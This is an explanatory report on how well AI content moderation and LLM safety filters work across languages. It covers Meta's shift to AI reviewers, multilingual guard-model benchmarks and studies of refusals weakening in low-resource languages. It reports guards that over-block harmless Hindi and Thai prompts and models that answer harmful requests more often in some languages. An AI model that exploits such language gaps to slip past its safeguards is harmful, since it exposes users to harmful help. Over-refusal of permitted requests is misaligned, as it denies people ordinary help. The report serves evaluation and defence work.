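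Meta also states that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. This is consistent with a 9% error rate among removals, because Meta removed less than 1% of all content. Users publish hundreds of billions of items each quarter, and 0.05% of 200 billion items would be 100 million wrongful removals.

These averages are not broken down by language, and they don't count posts that should have been removed but weren't. Two careful Burmese reviewers could have had excellent precision in 2015 by removing a few obvious posts while thousands of others stayed up.

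A company can also raise its precision by looking for fewer kinds of violation. When it announced its new AI systems, Meta (2026) said it had already reduced mistakes by concentrating its proactive enforcement on illegal content and the most severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation and scams. Narrowing enforcement in this way may leave more hate speech online.

To check for that, Meta estimates prevalence, the share of content views that go to violating posts, and reports that it has stayed steady in most areas. But this is also a global figure. If views in a small language make up 0.1% of the total, hate there could double without visibly changing it. The estimates also depend on who labels the sample. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), nudity on Instagram appeared to rise because reviewers labelled the samples differently after the company improved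 their training. Meta now also uses AI for some of this measurement. If the AI that measures and the AI that moderates both miss a slur, posts containing it will stay online and won't count as violations.

Article 42 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to report their moderation staff and indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official EU language. That covers 24 languages, including small ones such as Maltese and Estonian. It doesn't cover Arabic or Turkish, which millions of people in the EU speak, or Hindi, Amharic or Burmese.

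An accuracy rate based on moderation in the EU can't be assumed to hold in other countries where the same language is spoken. The rate for French, for example, mostly reflects posts from France and Belgium, not Senegal. A platform that estimates its errors from successful appeals also misses mistakes that nobody appealed and hateful posts on which its software took no action.

### Meta replaces reviewers with AI

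In March 2026 Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI for enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. This could be a large improvement for people whose language had no classifier, because even a mediocre Amharic model is more useful than none, as long as its mistakes don't silence too many people.

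Meta has published no accuracy figures by language, so its coverage of a language doesn't show how accurately it moderates that language. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that the company compares each model with its most experienced reviewers and deploys it only if it consistently does better than existing methods. It lists successes against scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, but none against hate speech. Its example of the AI's grasp of context and cultural nuance is a case involving a fake website that imitated a sporting goods shop.

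*Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise, 2026) reports, citing the Financial Times, that language models had replaced half of Meta's requests for human review by June. Meta expected them to handle 90% of tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) also gives 50% as the current share, but the 90% in its title is better read as a share of tasks than of staff. People still decide appeals against disabled accounts and other cases with serious consequences.

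Meta staff told the Financial Times that the company was rolling out AI moderation too quickly. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, one employee said that the models still removed or hid harmless content and that there was too little oversight. According to heise, insiders also complained of inadequate performance measurements, which Meta denied.

In November the Guardian reported similar complaints, this time specifically about languages other than English. Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, summarises employees' accounts of AI that handles nuance poorly, especially outside English, and wrongly removes posts. Some teams had half their former staff, and employees said users now found it harder to get mistakes corrected.

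Insiders can see errors that outsiders can't, but they may also notice failures more than successes, and some were watching colleagues lose their jobs. Outside counts are not much more reliable. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The monthly count rose more than sixfold, but part of the rise may come from more people knowing about the group and contacting it. The counts also aren't broken down by language.

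Meta replied to the Guardian that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more actual violations. Both figures are relative, so if human reviewers made 100 mistakes, the AI would make 87 on the same material.

### How an average can hide a small language

Suppose Meta compares its reviewers with an AI on 100,000 posts, 95,000 in a large language and 5,000 in a small one. A fifth of the posts in each language break the rules. The numbers below are invented, but they match the two percentages Meta gave if only wrongful removals count as mistakes.

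| | Large language | Small language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 19,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Violations found by people | 15,200 | 800 | 16,000 |
| Violations found by AI | 17,100 | 500 | 17,600 |
| Wrongful removals by people | 1,900 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Wrongful removals by AI | 1,540 | 200 | 1,740 |
| Precision of people | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| Precision of AI | 92% | 71% | 91% |

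For both languages combined, the AI finds 10% more violations, makes 13% fewer wrongful removals, and raises precision by two points. In the small language, it makes twice as many wrongful removals, recall falls from 80% to 50%, and precision drops by 18 points.

The change in the total is the weighted average of the changes in each language, and each weight is that language's share of the original mistakes. Here the small language has a weight of 5%, so

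0.05 × (+100%) + 0.95 × (−19%) ≈ −13%

In its statement, Meta gave averages but did not say how it weighted languages, countries or types of violation. If a language had a weight of 0.1%, its mistakes could increase tenfold and add less than one percentage point to the total. Counting every language equally would make a small language's losses more visible, but gains in several other languages could still cancel them out.

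Meta's figures are equally compatible with the opposite result, in which small languages gained the most. Human review was often worst in those languages, so an AI that reads Sinhala tolerably well might easily do better than an overworked team or a reviewer who relies on poor translations.

One reason for doubt is that the models learned partly from human reviewers' earlier decisions in appeals, according to heise. BSR found that reviewers misread Palestinian Arabic. A model trained on such decisions may copy the mistakes, as BSR suspected the older classifier had. Languages with few reviewers and few appeals will also have supplied few examples.

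Coded language adds another difficulty. In October 2026, the Oversight Board was taking public comments on the use of language models in moderation. CyberWell, a nonprofit that monitors antisemitism, submitted *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*. It includes an Instagram video celebrating the Holocaust in which a juice-box emoji stands for Jews, because "juice" and "Jews" sound alike in English. The pun doesn't work in most other languages, which have their own coded terms. A model could make 13% fewer mistakes on average and still have no examples of the coded terms people use in Sinhala.

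## Whether safety filters for language models work across languages and cultures

Platforms now use language models to moderate posts, but the models also need safeguards because people ask them for help with fraud, weapons or harassment. Developers build these safeguards mostly from English data. Studies of how well the safeguards work in other languages seem to contradict each other, partly because some test whether a model refuses harmful requests and others test whether a separate filter recognises such requests.

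### Refusing a request and screening it

Developers train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests. Many also add a guard model to screen the user's prompts, the chatbot's answers or both.

Researchers test refusals by sending a chatbot harmful requests and judging its answers. Many of these tests contain no harmless requests, so a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score. Researchers test a guard model by giving it labelled texts, usually both harmful and harmless, and counting the harmful texts it misses and the harmless ones it flags.

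A user gets a harmful answer only if both the chatbot and its guard fail. Suppose a chatbot answers half of all harmful requests in Hausa and its guard misses 10% of them. If the two fail independently, 5% of the requests get a harmful answer. If they fail on the same requests, which is likely when both were trained on English, the share could reach 10%. Errors on harmless requests add up, because either safeguard can turn a request away. If the guard blocks 20% of harmless requests and the chatbot refuses 5% of the rest, together they turn away 24%.

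### Guard models trained on translations

Few languages have enough labelled prompts to train a guard model, so developers translate English ones. For *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model for 17 languages on 1.91 million records. They made 1.47 million records by machine-translating WildGuardMix, an English safety dataset, and took another 0.43 million from real conversations between users and chatbots.

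Each translation kept the label of its English original, which assumes that translation didn't change the meaning. To check this, Kumar and colleagues had three speakers of each language judge 50 records in both English and translation. The majority labels for the two versions nearly always matched, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94. But alpha between the annotators was only 0.46, so they often disagreed about what was harmful. The check therefore shows that the translations preserved the meaning, but not that people in Thailand or Poland would have chosen the English labels.

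A translated dataset also lacks requests that nobody made in English. One of the 50 studies reviewed in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) found that a chatbot, when used in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. An English dataset is unlikely to mention those products. Real conversations also contain a different mix of harms from WildGuardMix. Sexual content and sex crimes were the most common harms in the conversations that Kumar and colleagues used, while non-violent crime and hate were the most common in WildGuardMix.

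Translated tests can hide this weakness. On PolyGuardPrompts, which was translated from WildGuardMix, the main version of PolyGuard reached an F1 of 85 when trained only on translations and 65 when trained only on real conversations. On a collection of other toxicity and safety datasets, the version trained on conversations did slightly better, with an average recall of 82% against 80%. Much of the apparent benefit of training on translated data came from testing on translated data.

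### Harm that guards miss

Kumar and colleagues also ran several guards on toxic texts from existing datasets. The table shows the share that each guard caught.

| Guard | English | Portuguese | Ukrainian | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 85% | 84% | 65% | 46% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% | 54% | 10% | 12% |
| DuoGuard | 94% | 74% | 1% | 9% |
| Google's moderation service | 95% | 98% | 87% | 42% |
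| Aegis | 80% | 87% | 63% | 67% |

PolyGuard missed more than half of the toxic Thai tweets, although Thai is one of its training languages and Ukrainian isn't. The datasets differ in difficulty and in what they count as toxic, so these figures can't show that Thai is harder than Ukrainian. Comparing guards on the same dataset is safer. DuoGuard was almost the best on English and nearly useless on Ukrainian, so its English score would have been a very poor guide to its performance on Ukrainian.

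Aegis, whose training data is English-centred, caught the most Thai toxicity. This could mean that it identifies toxic Thai text accurately, or that it flags a lot of Thai text whether or not it is toxic. The scores can't distinguish the two because they cover only toxic texts, so a filter that flagged everything would score 100%.

MultiJail gives a cleaner comparison between languages because it contains the same requests in English and nine other languages. PolyGuard's F1 was 94 in English and 86 in the other languages, while DuoGuard's fell from 89 to 42. Another guard model produced the labels, so small differences are unreliable, but DuoGuard's 47-point drop is too large to dismiss.

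### Harmless prompts that guards block

*HaloGuard 1.0* (July 2026), a report from the company Astroware AI, describes a guard that screens prompts but not answers. When the developers translated only harmful prompts into other languages, nearly all the training text in non-Latin scripts was unsafe, so the guard learned to treat the script itself as a warning sign. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with almost complete confidence.

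For the released version, the developers paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same topic and translated both into 46 languages. For example, a question about how to commit arson is paired with one about how investigators recognise it. The table shows the results for the models with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters. The report groups the languages, and its averages are consistent with the 17 languages in PolyGuardPrompts. If those are the languages used, the "Indic" group contains only Hindi and the "Southeast Asian" group only Thai.

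| Language | Harmless flagged, 0.8B | Harmful missed, 0.8B | Harmless flagged, 4B | Harmful missed, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Ten other European languages | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Hindi | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
| Thai | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |

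The guard misses few harmful prompts in any of these languages, but the smaller version blocks about two thirds of the harmless prompts in Hindi and Thai. If 1% of Thai prompts were harmful and these rates held, then out of every 1,000 prompts the smaller version would block 9 of the 10 harmful ones and 621 of the 990 harmless ones. Everyday prompts are probably easier to classify than those in the test, so there should be fewer false alarms in practice.

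On the test that produced these rates, English has a false positive rate of 22.1%, about the same as Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic. A general bias against non-Latin scripts therefore can't explain the results for Hindi and Thai. The report's text instead compares the other languages' rates with a 4.3% rate for English from other, easier benchmarks, which makes over-blocking look four or five times worse even in Chinese and Arabic.

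The developers' own figures don't support their explanation that the Indic and Southeast Asian groups had too few harmful training examples. Harmful prompts made up 29% of the Indic data and 30% of the Southeast Asian data, compared with 25% for Chinese, Japanese and Korean and 28% for the Arabic-script languages, where the guard did much better. Hindi and Thai speakers would have to read a sample of the wrongly flagged prompts to find out whether the errors come from the translations, the labels or the guard.

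HaloGuard's training data includes seven African languages that are not in PolyGuardPrompts. HaloGuard's translations into these languages were the hardest to check. An automatic checker rejected 29 of 30 harmful Amharic translations that manual review found accurate. The developers switched the checker off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba and used simpler filters instead. The report gives no error rates for any of these languages.

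### Prompts by native speakers

Tests written by native speakers can include harms that translated tests leave out. Lemofouet and colleagues describe two datasets for Southeast Asia: SEA-SafeguardBench, which has prompts written in local languages, and SEALSBench, which mixes local and translated prompts in nine languages. A guard trained on SEALSBench blocked far more of the harmful prompts than Llama Guard did, partly because it was trained on the same kind of data it was tested on. The Nigerian hate speech classifier had a similar advantage on Nigerian tweets. Training on local data can still be worthwhile. Adding simple translations to the training data of LionGuard 2, a guard developed in Singapore, made it worse.

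Locally written tests make it harder to compare languages. If a filter catches 80% of Malay prompts and 60% of Thai ones, the Thai prompts may be harder. Translated prompts solve that problem but leave out local harms. *LinguaSafe* (2025) combines translated, adapted and native prompts in 12 languages, and tests whether models are too cautious. However, only some of its prompts are native, and those have no counterparts in other languages.

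In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) made two versions of each harmful prompt in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For one, native speakers corrected a literal translation of an English prompt. For the other, they rewrote the prompt to fit local life and ways of speaking.

They didn't test a guard or read the models' answers. Instead, they looked for a sign of refusal inside models with seven to eight billion parameters. For English, they averaged the internal representations of harmful prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones. This gives a direction, r_en, which earlier research has linked to refusal. They calculated the corresponding direction r_L for each African language and measured how much of the English direction it contains:

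retained share = (r_en · r_L) / (r_en · r_en)

The share is 100% if harmful prompts shift the model's internal state as far along this direction as they do in English, and zero if they don't shift it along this direction at all. The share was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, and negative in several of them. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%.

Rewriting the prompts to suit the local culture changed the share by at most about three percentage points. Literal translation alone therefore accounts for nearly all the loss, which suggests that the language matters more than the cultural content. The low shares don't prove that a model would answer a request in Twi, because it could still refuse through some other internal mechanism.

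### Tests built on national rules

Countries also differ in what they forbid. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, used GPT-5 to extract safety rules from 17 laws, draft laws and guidelines in 13 jurisdictions. Language models then wrote prompts and answers that break or follow each rule, directly in the language concerned. The benchmark has 13 language settings, with French and Canadian French as separate ones. (ML-Bench, which Lemofouet and colleagues include in their review, appears to be an earlier version.)

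Five language models labelled each BabelSafe example against its rule, and the researchers kept only the examples on which at least four models agreed. In a sample, people who spoke the language agreed with 82% of the labels. That is reasonable, but roughly one in five human judgements differed from the label BabelSafe treats as correct.

The table shows the share of harmful prompts that some of the guards caught. "Direct" prompts break a rule openly, and "professional" ones make a similar request in official or technical language with local details.

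| Guard | Knew the local rule? | Direct | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | No | 30% | 16% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | No | 44% | 4% |
| PolyGuard | No | 67% | 21% |
| BabelGuard 1.5B | From training | 83% | 57% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Rule in the prompt | 94% | 72% |
| BabelGuard 7B | Both | 99% | 97% |

Unlike the others, the first three guards classified each prompt using their own lists of harms. A low score can mean that the guard misinterpreted the prompt, or that its list doesn't include what the local rule forbids. For example, some BabelSafe rules concern how companies develop and deploy AI, which a general list of harms may not cover. Such a gap would be meaning shift, which better translation wouldn't fix.

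The researchers trained their own guard, BabelGuard, on 31,000 examples from the same process that produced the test, so the result for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which had no such training, is more informative. When given the local rule, gpt-oss-safeguard caught 94% of the direct prompts but also flagged 27% of the harmless ones. Supplying the local rule looks like a promising alternative to retraining a guard for every country, but a fair test would compare the same guard with and without the rule.

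### A formula for refusals

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, studied refusals rather than guard models. They sent the 315 requests in MultiJail, each in ten languages, to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They ran most models at four levels of randomness, which gave 61 configurations, and made ten attempts per request, which produced 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 judged whether each response was safe. On a sample of 300, it agreed with one human evaluator 93% of the time and with another 97% of the time.

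A simple refusal rate doesn't show why a model failed. Zhang and colleagues therefore used item response theory, which testing experts developed to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the models are the pupils. The chance that model j responds safely to prompt i in language L is:

P(safe) = σ(α_i [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

As before, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

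| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ_j | Model robustness: how reliably the model responds safely in general |
| δ_jL | How much safer or less safe this model is in language L than in English |
| β_i | Prompt difficulty: how hard it is to respond safely to the prompt in English |
| γ_L | Language difficulty: how much harder language L makes every prompt for every model |
| τ_iL | Prompt-specific gap: extra difficulty of this prompt in this language |
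| α_i | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. If a model has a robustness of 1, a prompt has a difficulty of −1, and α is 1, the chance of a safe response in English is σ(2), or 88%. If Swahili adds 0.5 to the difficulty of every prompt, the chance falls to σ(1.5), or 82%. If this prompt has an additional gap of 2 in Swahili, the chance falls to σ(−0.5), or 38%. That last drop might not be visible in an average over many prompts.

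A gap of this kind is an example of differential item functioning, in which a test item is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. For example, a maths problem about cricket may be harder for pupils who have never seen the game than for equally able pupils who have.

The responses alone can't separate language difficulty (γ) from the prompt-specific gaps (τ), because raising γ by one and lowering every τ by one gives the same predictions. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues found 40 prompts that behaved similarly in all languages and kept their gaps close to zero. They also assumed the other gaps were small unless the data clearly showed otherwise.

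### Models that were least safe in English

Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave more unsafe responses in English than in any other language. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Grok's configurations gave unsafe responses an average of 22% of the time in English and 12% in Bengali. OpenAI's models showed the more familiar pattern and often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

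Most of the 22 configurations are the same few models at different settings, so they are not independent cases. With one setting per model, English was the least safe language for 6 of 16 models. The ranking of languages hardly matters in practice for DeepSeek, because only about 3% of its responses were unsafe overall.

Grok doesn't seem to have looked safer in Bengali just because it didn't understand the requests. Zhang and colleagues checked its responses in English and the three lowest-resource languages, and found signs of incomprehension in only about 2% of them. After they corrected for this, English was still six to ten points worse. English was also the least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations on XSafety, another benchmark, though more of these were OpenAI models and fewer were Grok. The researchers don't know the cause, but they suspect that developers balance helpfulness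 and safety differently.

Language alone is a poor predictor of whether a given response will be safe. A prediction based only on each language's average had an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing, while the full formula reached 0.94. The model and the user's request matter much more. Similarly, differences between individuals explained far more of the variation in offensiveness ratings than differences between countries did.

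### Bad translations and cultural gaps

Translation quality explains about 1% of the variation in the prompt-specific gaps. Prompts with worse translations tend to have larger gaps, but the correlation is only about −0.10. Native speakers' ratings of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts gave an even weaker correlation.

Translation errors can still decide the result for individual prompts. Native speakers found problems in 11% of the translations, although MultiJail's translators were supposed to be native speakers too. In one Bengali prompt about selling drugs to children, the word for "drugs" means medicine, so a model that answers it hasn't necessarily failed. A prompt about stealing a car, which became a question about warming one up in Bengali, accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps across all languages. Anyone using these benchmarks should read the prompts with the largest gaps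 before attributing those gaps to the model.

Cultural mismatch may explain some of the rest. Native speakers examined 30 prompts that had perfect translations and very large gaps, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One asks for a person's US Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in many countries. In five of the 12, the translated request also sounded less threatening or less specific than the English, or differed in formality. This is weak evidence, because 30 prompts is a small sample and some prompts with ordinary gaps may have similar mismatches. Zhang and colleagues call the explanation plausible but unconfirmed.

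MultiJail has another weakness that affects every language. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 prompts as mostly harmless, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using the user's credit card details. The benchmark rewards models for refusing these prompts, even though refusing them is unhelpful.

### Weaker safety in low-resource languages

Most earlier studies found that models are less safe in languages with little training data. The 2024 paper that introduced MultiJail, for example, found that harmful content was about three times as likely in such languages. *LSR* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Zhang and colleagues also used, refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only 35% to 55% in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala.

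These findings are compatible with Grok's results, because models differ. Suppose one model gives unsafe answers to 5% of requests in English and 15% in Swahili, and another to 35% in English and 19% in Swahili. On average, the two models are less safe in English (20% unsafe answers against 17%), although the first gives unsafe answers three times as often in Swahili. A model that often gives unsafe answers in English also has less room to get worse in another language than one that refuses 90% of harmful requests.

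Swahili, Bengali and Javanese, the lowest-resource languages in MultiJail, each have at least tens of millions of speakers. Igala has far fewer speakers and much less text online, so models have probably learned it less well. Good results in Swahili therefore don't rule out a serious weakness in Igala.

Even in the study by Zhang and colleagues, models had particular problems with low-resource languages. After adjusting for each language's general difficulty, 44% of the ordinary prompts were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Models also responded less consistently in low-resource languages, refusing a request on one attempt and answering it on the next, so testing each prompt only once is especially unreliable in those languages.

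### Languages that benchmarks leave out

Mustafa and Wu (2026) audited multilingual safety benchmarks and, according to the Journal of Online Trust and Safety, found systematic gaps in their coverage of low-resource languages. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, says in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that most benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 languages. It adds that developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, and when they do, it is only in a few languages with plenty of data.

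Adding benchmarks doesn't help much if they all cover the same languages. MultiJail, PolyGuardPrompts and BabelSafe together cover 22 languages. Swahili is the only one from sub-Saharan Africa, and Hindi and Bengali are the only ones from South Asia. Burmese, Sinhala and Amharic are missing, despite Facebook's earlier failures in Myanmar, Sri Lanka and Ethiopia. Indonesian and Urdu are missing too.

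Safety research also favors English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that the gap between English and other languages was growing. Even languages with plenty of data received little attention. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) classifies every African language missing from FLORES-200, a widely used translation test, as needing basic resources before it is ready for a safety benchmark. Tigré is one of these languages.

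A benchmark can also list a language without having good data for it. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) separately examined the Hausa, Swahili and French parts of 21 resources in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*. They found unclear origins, unreliable labels, restricted access, missing types of harm and the same data reused in several datasets. These problems were only partly related to how much data a language has, so even a developer who needs a safety filter for French can't assume that the French part of a multilingual benchmark is sound.

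## Testing and adapting a classifier for a new country

Benchmarks leave out many of the places where people use these classifiers, so anyone who uses one in a new country has to test it there. Testing is simple, but hateful posts are so rare that finding enough of them takes a lot of reading.

### From a decision to an error rate

Before a forum tests a hate speech classifier in a country where nobody has tried it, its staff should decide what will happen to flagged posts and how to weigh missed hateful posts against false alarms. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a test result is acceptable. One correct flag in ten may be good enough if moderators read every flagged post, but it clearly isn't if the software hides posts without review. Staff who consider one missed hateful post as bad as nine false alarms should flag every post with at least a 10% chance of being hateful.

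The next step is to write the definition, with help from people who know the country. It should list the groups it protects and explain how to treat local slurs, quotations and reclaimed words. The definition has to come before the labels because it determines them, and changing it can change which classifier does better. For example, the Nigerian classifier fell behind Perspective when researchers relabelled tweets under Twitter's policy.

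The staff then draw a random sample from everything users posted over several weeks, including posts that moderators have since removed. They sample at random rather than by keyword because a keyword search would have missed nearly all the hateful tweets in the random Nigerian sample.

Several local people should label each post without seeing the classifier's score, and some of them should belong to the groups that abusers target. Their labels are worth checking against an outsider's. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had six people label German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants, then asked an expert to relabel 120 of them. The expert agreed with the majority label on 88% of these comments, and agreed with individual annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other, which is a good sign that the majority label is meaningful.

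Once they have the labels, the staff calculate precision and recall at the threshold they intend to use, which they should set before looking at the test results. Overall accuracy would be of little use. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, built a crude filter that removed any comment containing one of ten keywords. On 1.7 million news comments, of which 5.9% were toxic, it was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic comments. The staff also need to know whether a classifier removes too much or too little, which F1 doesn't show.

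Finally, they should repeat the test, because slang changes, and an election or a war can change both the targets of hate and the base rate.

### What each way of splitting the data measures

Developers often want to use labelled data from several countries to estimate how well a classifier would work in another. The estimate depends on which data they keep out of training.

| Data kept for the test | What the score estimates |
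|---|---|
| Random posts from all countries | Performance on more posts from the same countries, sources and period |
| All posts in one language | Performance in a language without labelled examples |
| All posts from one country | Performance in a country without labelled examples |
| All posts after a certain date | Performance if the model stays in use without retraining |

Suppose a developer pools 10,000 posts from each of ten countries, trains a classifier on a random four-fifths and tests it on the rest. The training data then includes about 8,000 posts from every country in the test. Those posts contain each country's slurs, politicians and targets, and their labels reflect how that country's annotators apply the definition. The classifier would have no such training data from an eleventh country.

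A better estimate comes from testing on each country in turn, training on the other nine each time, and reporting all ten scores. The spread matters as much as the average. If nine scores are near 0.75 and one is 0.40, the classifier could also score near 0.40 in a new country.

When a classifier is tested on a language left out of its training, the test data often differ from the training data in more than language. Bokaei and colleagues tested every model on 13 languages it had not been fine-tuned on, but each language also came with its own dataset, definition and sampling method. In *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of language from that of the dataset. They trained mBERT on OLID, an English dataset of offensive language, and tested it on MLMA, which has posts in English, French and Arabic.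 Macro-F1 was 0.795 on OLID's own test set but 0.431 on MLMA's English posts. They attribute this loss of 0.364 to the change of dataset, and the further losses of 0.065 in French and 0.177 in Arabic to the change of language.

The dataset clearly mattered, but the subtraction doesn't fully isolate either effect. About a third of OLID's training posts are offensive, compared with 88% of MLMA's English test posts, 80% of the French and 73% of the Arabic. Both effects therefore include a change in the share of offensive posts, which alters macro-F1 by itself. A model that labelled every English post in MLMA offensive would have had a macro-F1 of 0.47, higher than the transferred model's.

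Too few studies test a classifier on data newer than its training data. Hakimi and colleagues, for example, took their training and test comments from the same period. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) shows that such tests are possible in other fields. Its datasets include satellite images split by region and date, and income data split by US state and year.

### How many posts to label

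At a base rate of 0.3%, a random sample of 20,000 posts contains about 60 hateful ones. Recall depends only on those 60, however many harmless posts the annotators read. If the classifier catches half of them, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 0.13

True recall could therefore be anywhere from about 37% to 63%. With 31 hateful posts, one fewer than Tonneau and colleagues found among 30,000 Portuguese tweets, the margin of error is 18 points either way. A margin of 10 points requires about 96 hateful posts, which takes a random sample of about 32,000 posts. A margin of 5 points requires 384 hateful posts, which takes a random sample of about 128,000.

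Comparing two tests is even harder. If the forum finds 60 hateful posts this year and another 60 next year, the margin of error for the difference in recall is 18 points, so a fall from 50% to 40% could easily go unnoticed.

Measuring precision takes much less work than measuring recall because annotators need to read only posts that the classifier flagged. A random sample of 384 flagged posts is enough for a margin of error of 5 percentage points or less. This difference in work is one reason to be suspicious of a company that publishes its precision but not its recall.

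### Labelling more of the high-scoring posts

The forum can reduce the number of posts annotators have to read by labelling a larger share of the high-scoring posts than of the rest. Suppose the classifier flags 3.2% of the million posts and catches half of the hateful ones, which is about as good a ranking as in the 2026 Twitter samples. Annotators then label one in ten of the flagged posts and one in a hundred of the others.

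| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 32,000 | 968,000 |
| Posts labelled | 3,200 | 9,680 |
| Hateful posts found | 150 | 15 |
| Weight of each labelled post | 10 | 100 |
| Estimated hateful posts | 1,500 | 1,500 |

The weight is the number of posts that each labelled post represents. Estimated recall is 1,500/3,000, or 50%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The annotators read 12,880 posts, but a simple random sample would need about 18,400 for the same margin.

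Wei and colleagues used more score bands and saved up to half of the labels in simulations on the news comments. They recommend making bands with equal numbers of posts, labelling a small pilot sample from each, and using most of the remaining labels on the bands where the pilot found a mixture of toxic and harmless comments. Using too many bands wastes labels on the pilot samples.

The gain depends on how well the classifier ranks the posts. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a model that finds paragraphs about wages in interview notes, and most of those paragraphs scored above 0.9. Sampling 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands reduced the typical error of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014. The gain should be smaller for hate speech classifiers, because they give many hateful posts low scores.

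Annotators still have to read low-scoring posts. If the forum labelled only flagged posts, every hateful post it found would be one the classifier had caught, and recall would appear to be 100%. The posts the classifier misses, like the Hindi insult that Perspective scored at 0.10, often show what local knowledge it lacks.

A poor classifier makes this method less efficient but doesn't bias the result, as long as the weights are right and people supply the labels. Annotators' mistakes are more serious. If an annotator wrongly labels one more unflagged post hateful, the estimate gains 100 hateful posts and recall falls by 1.6 points, so a second person should check every such label. *Agile Modeling* (2023), which describes a tool for building image classifiers, left out the weights because the weight for the lowest band would have been extremely large. Unweighted scores can help compare two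 models on the same sample, but they don't estimate precision or recall in actual use.

### What a few hundred local labels add

If the classifier does badly in the test, the obvious fix is to train it on some local posts. Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022) measured how many posts this takes in *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*. They trained XLM-T on between 10 and 2,000 posts in each of five languages, with ten random samples of each size. They first trained some versions on 20,000 English posts. The table gives average macro-F1 with one of their three English datasets.

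| Language | 20 local | 200 local | 2,000 local | English, then 20 local | English, then 200 | English, then 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Portuguese | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Arabic | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Italian | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

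Most of the improvement came from the first 200 local posts. After that, each doubling of the data added roughly the same small amount, so each further point took more posts than the last. Performance in Spanish still rose by 7 to 11 points between 200 and 2,000 posts, which may well be worth paying for. English data helped most when there were few local posts and made little difference by 2,000.

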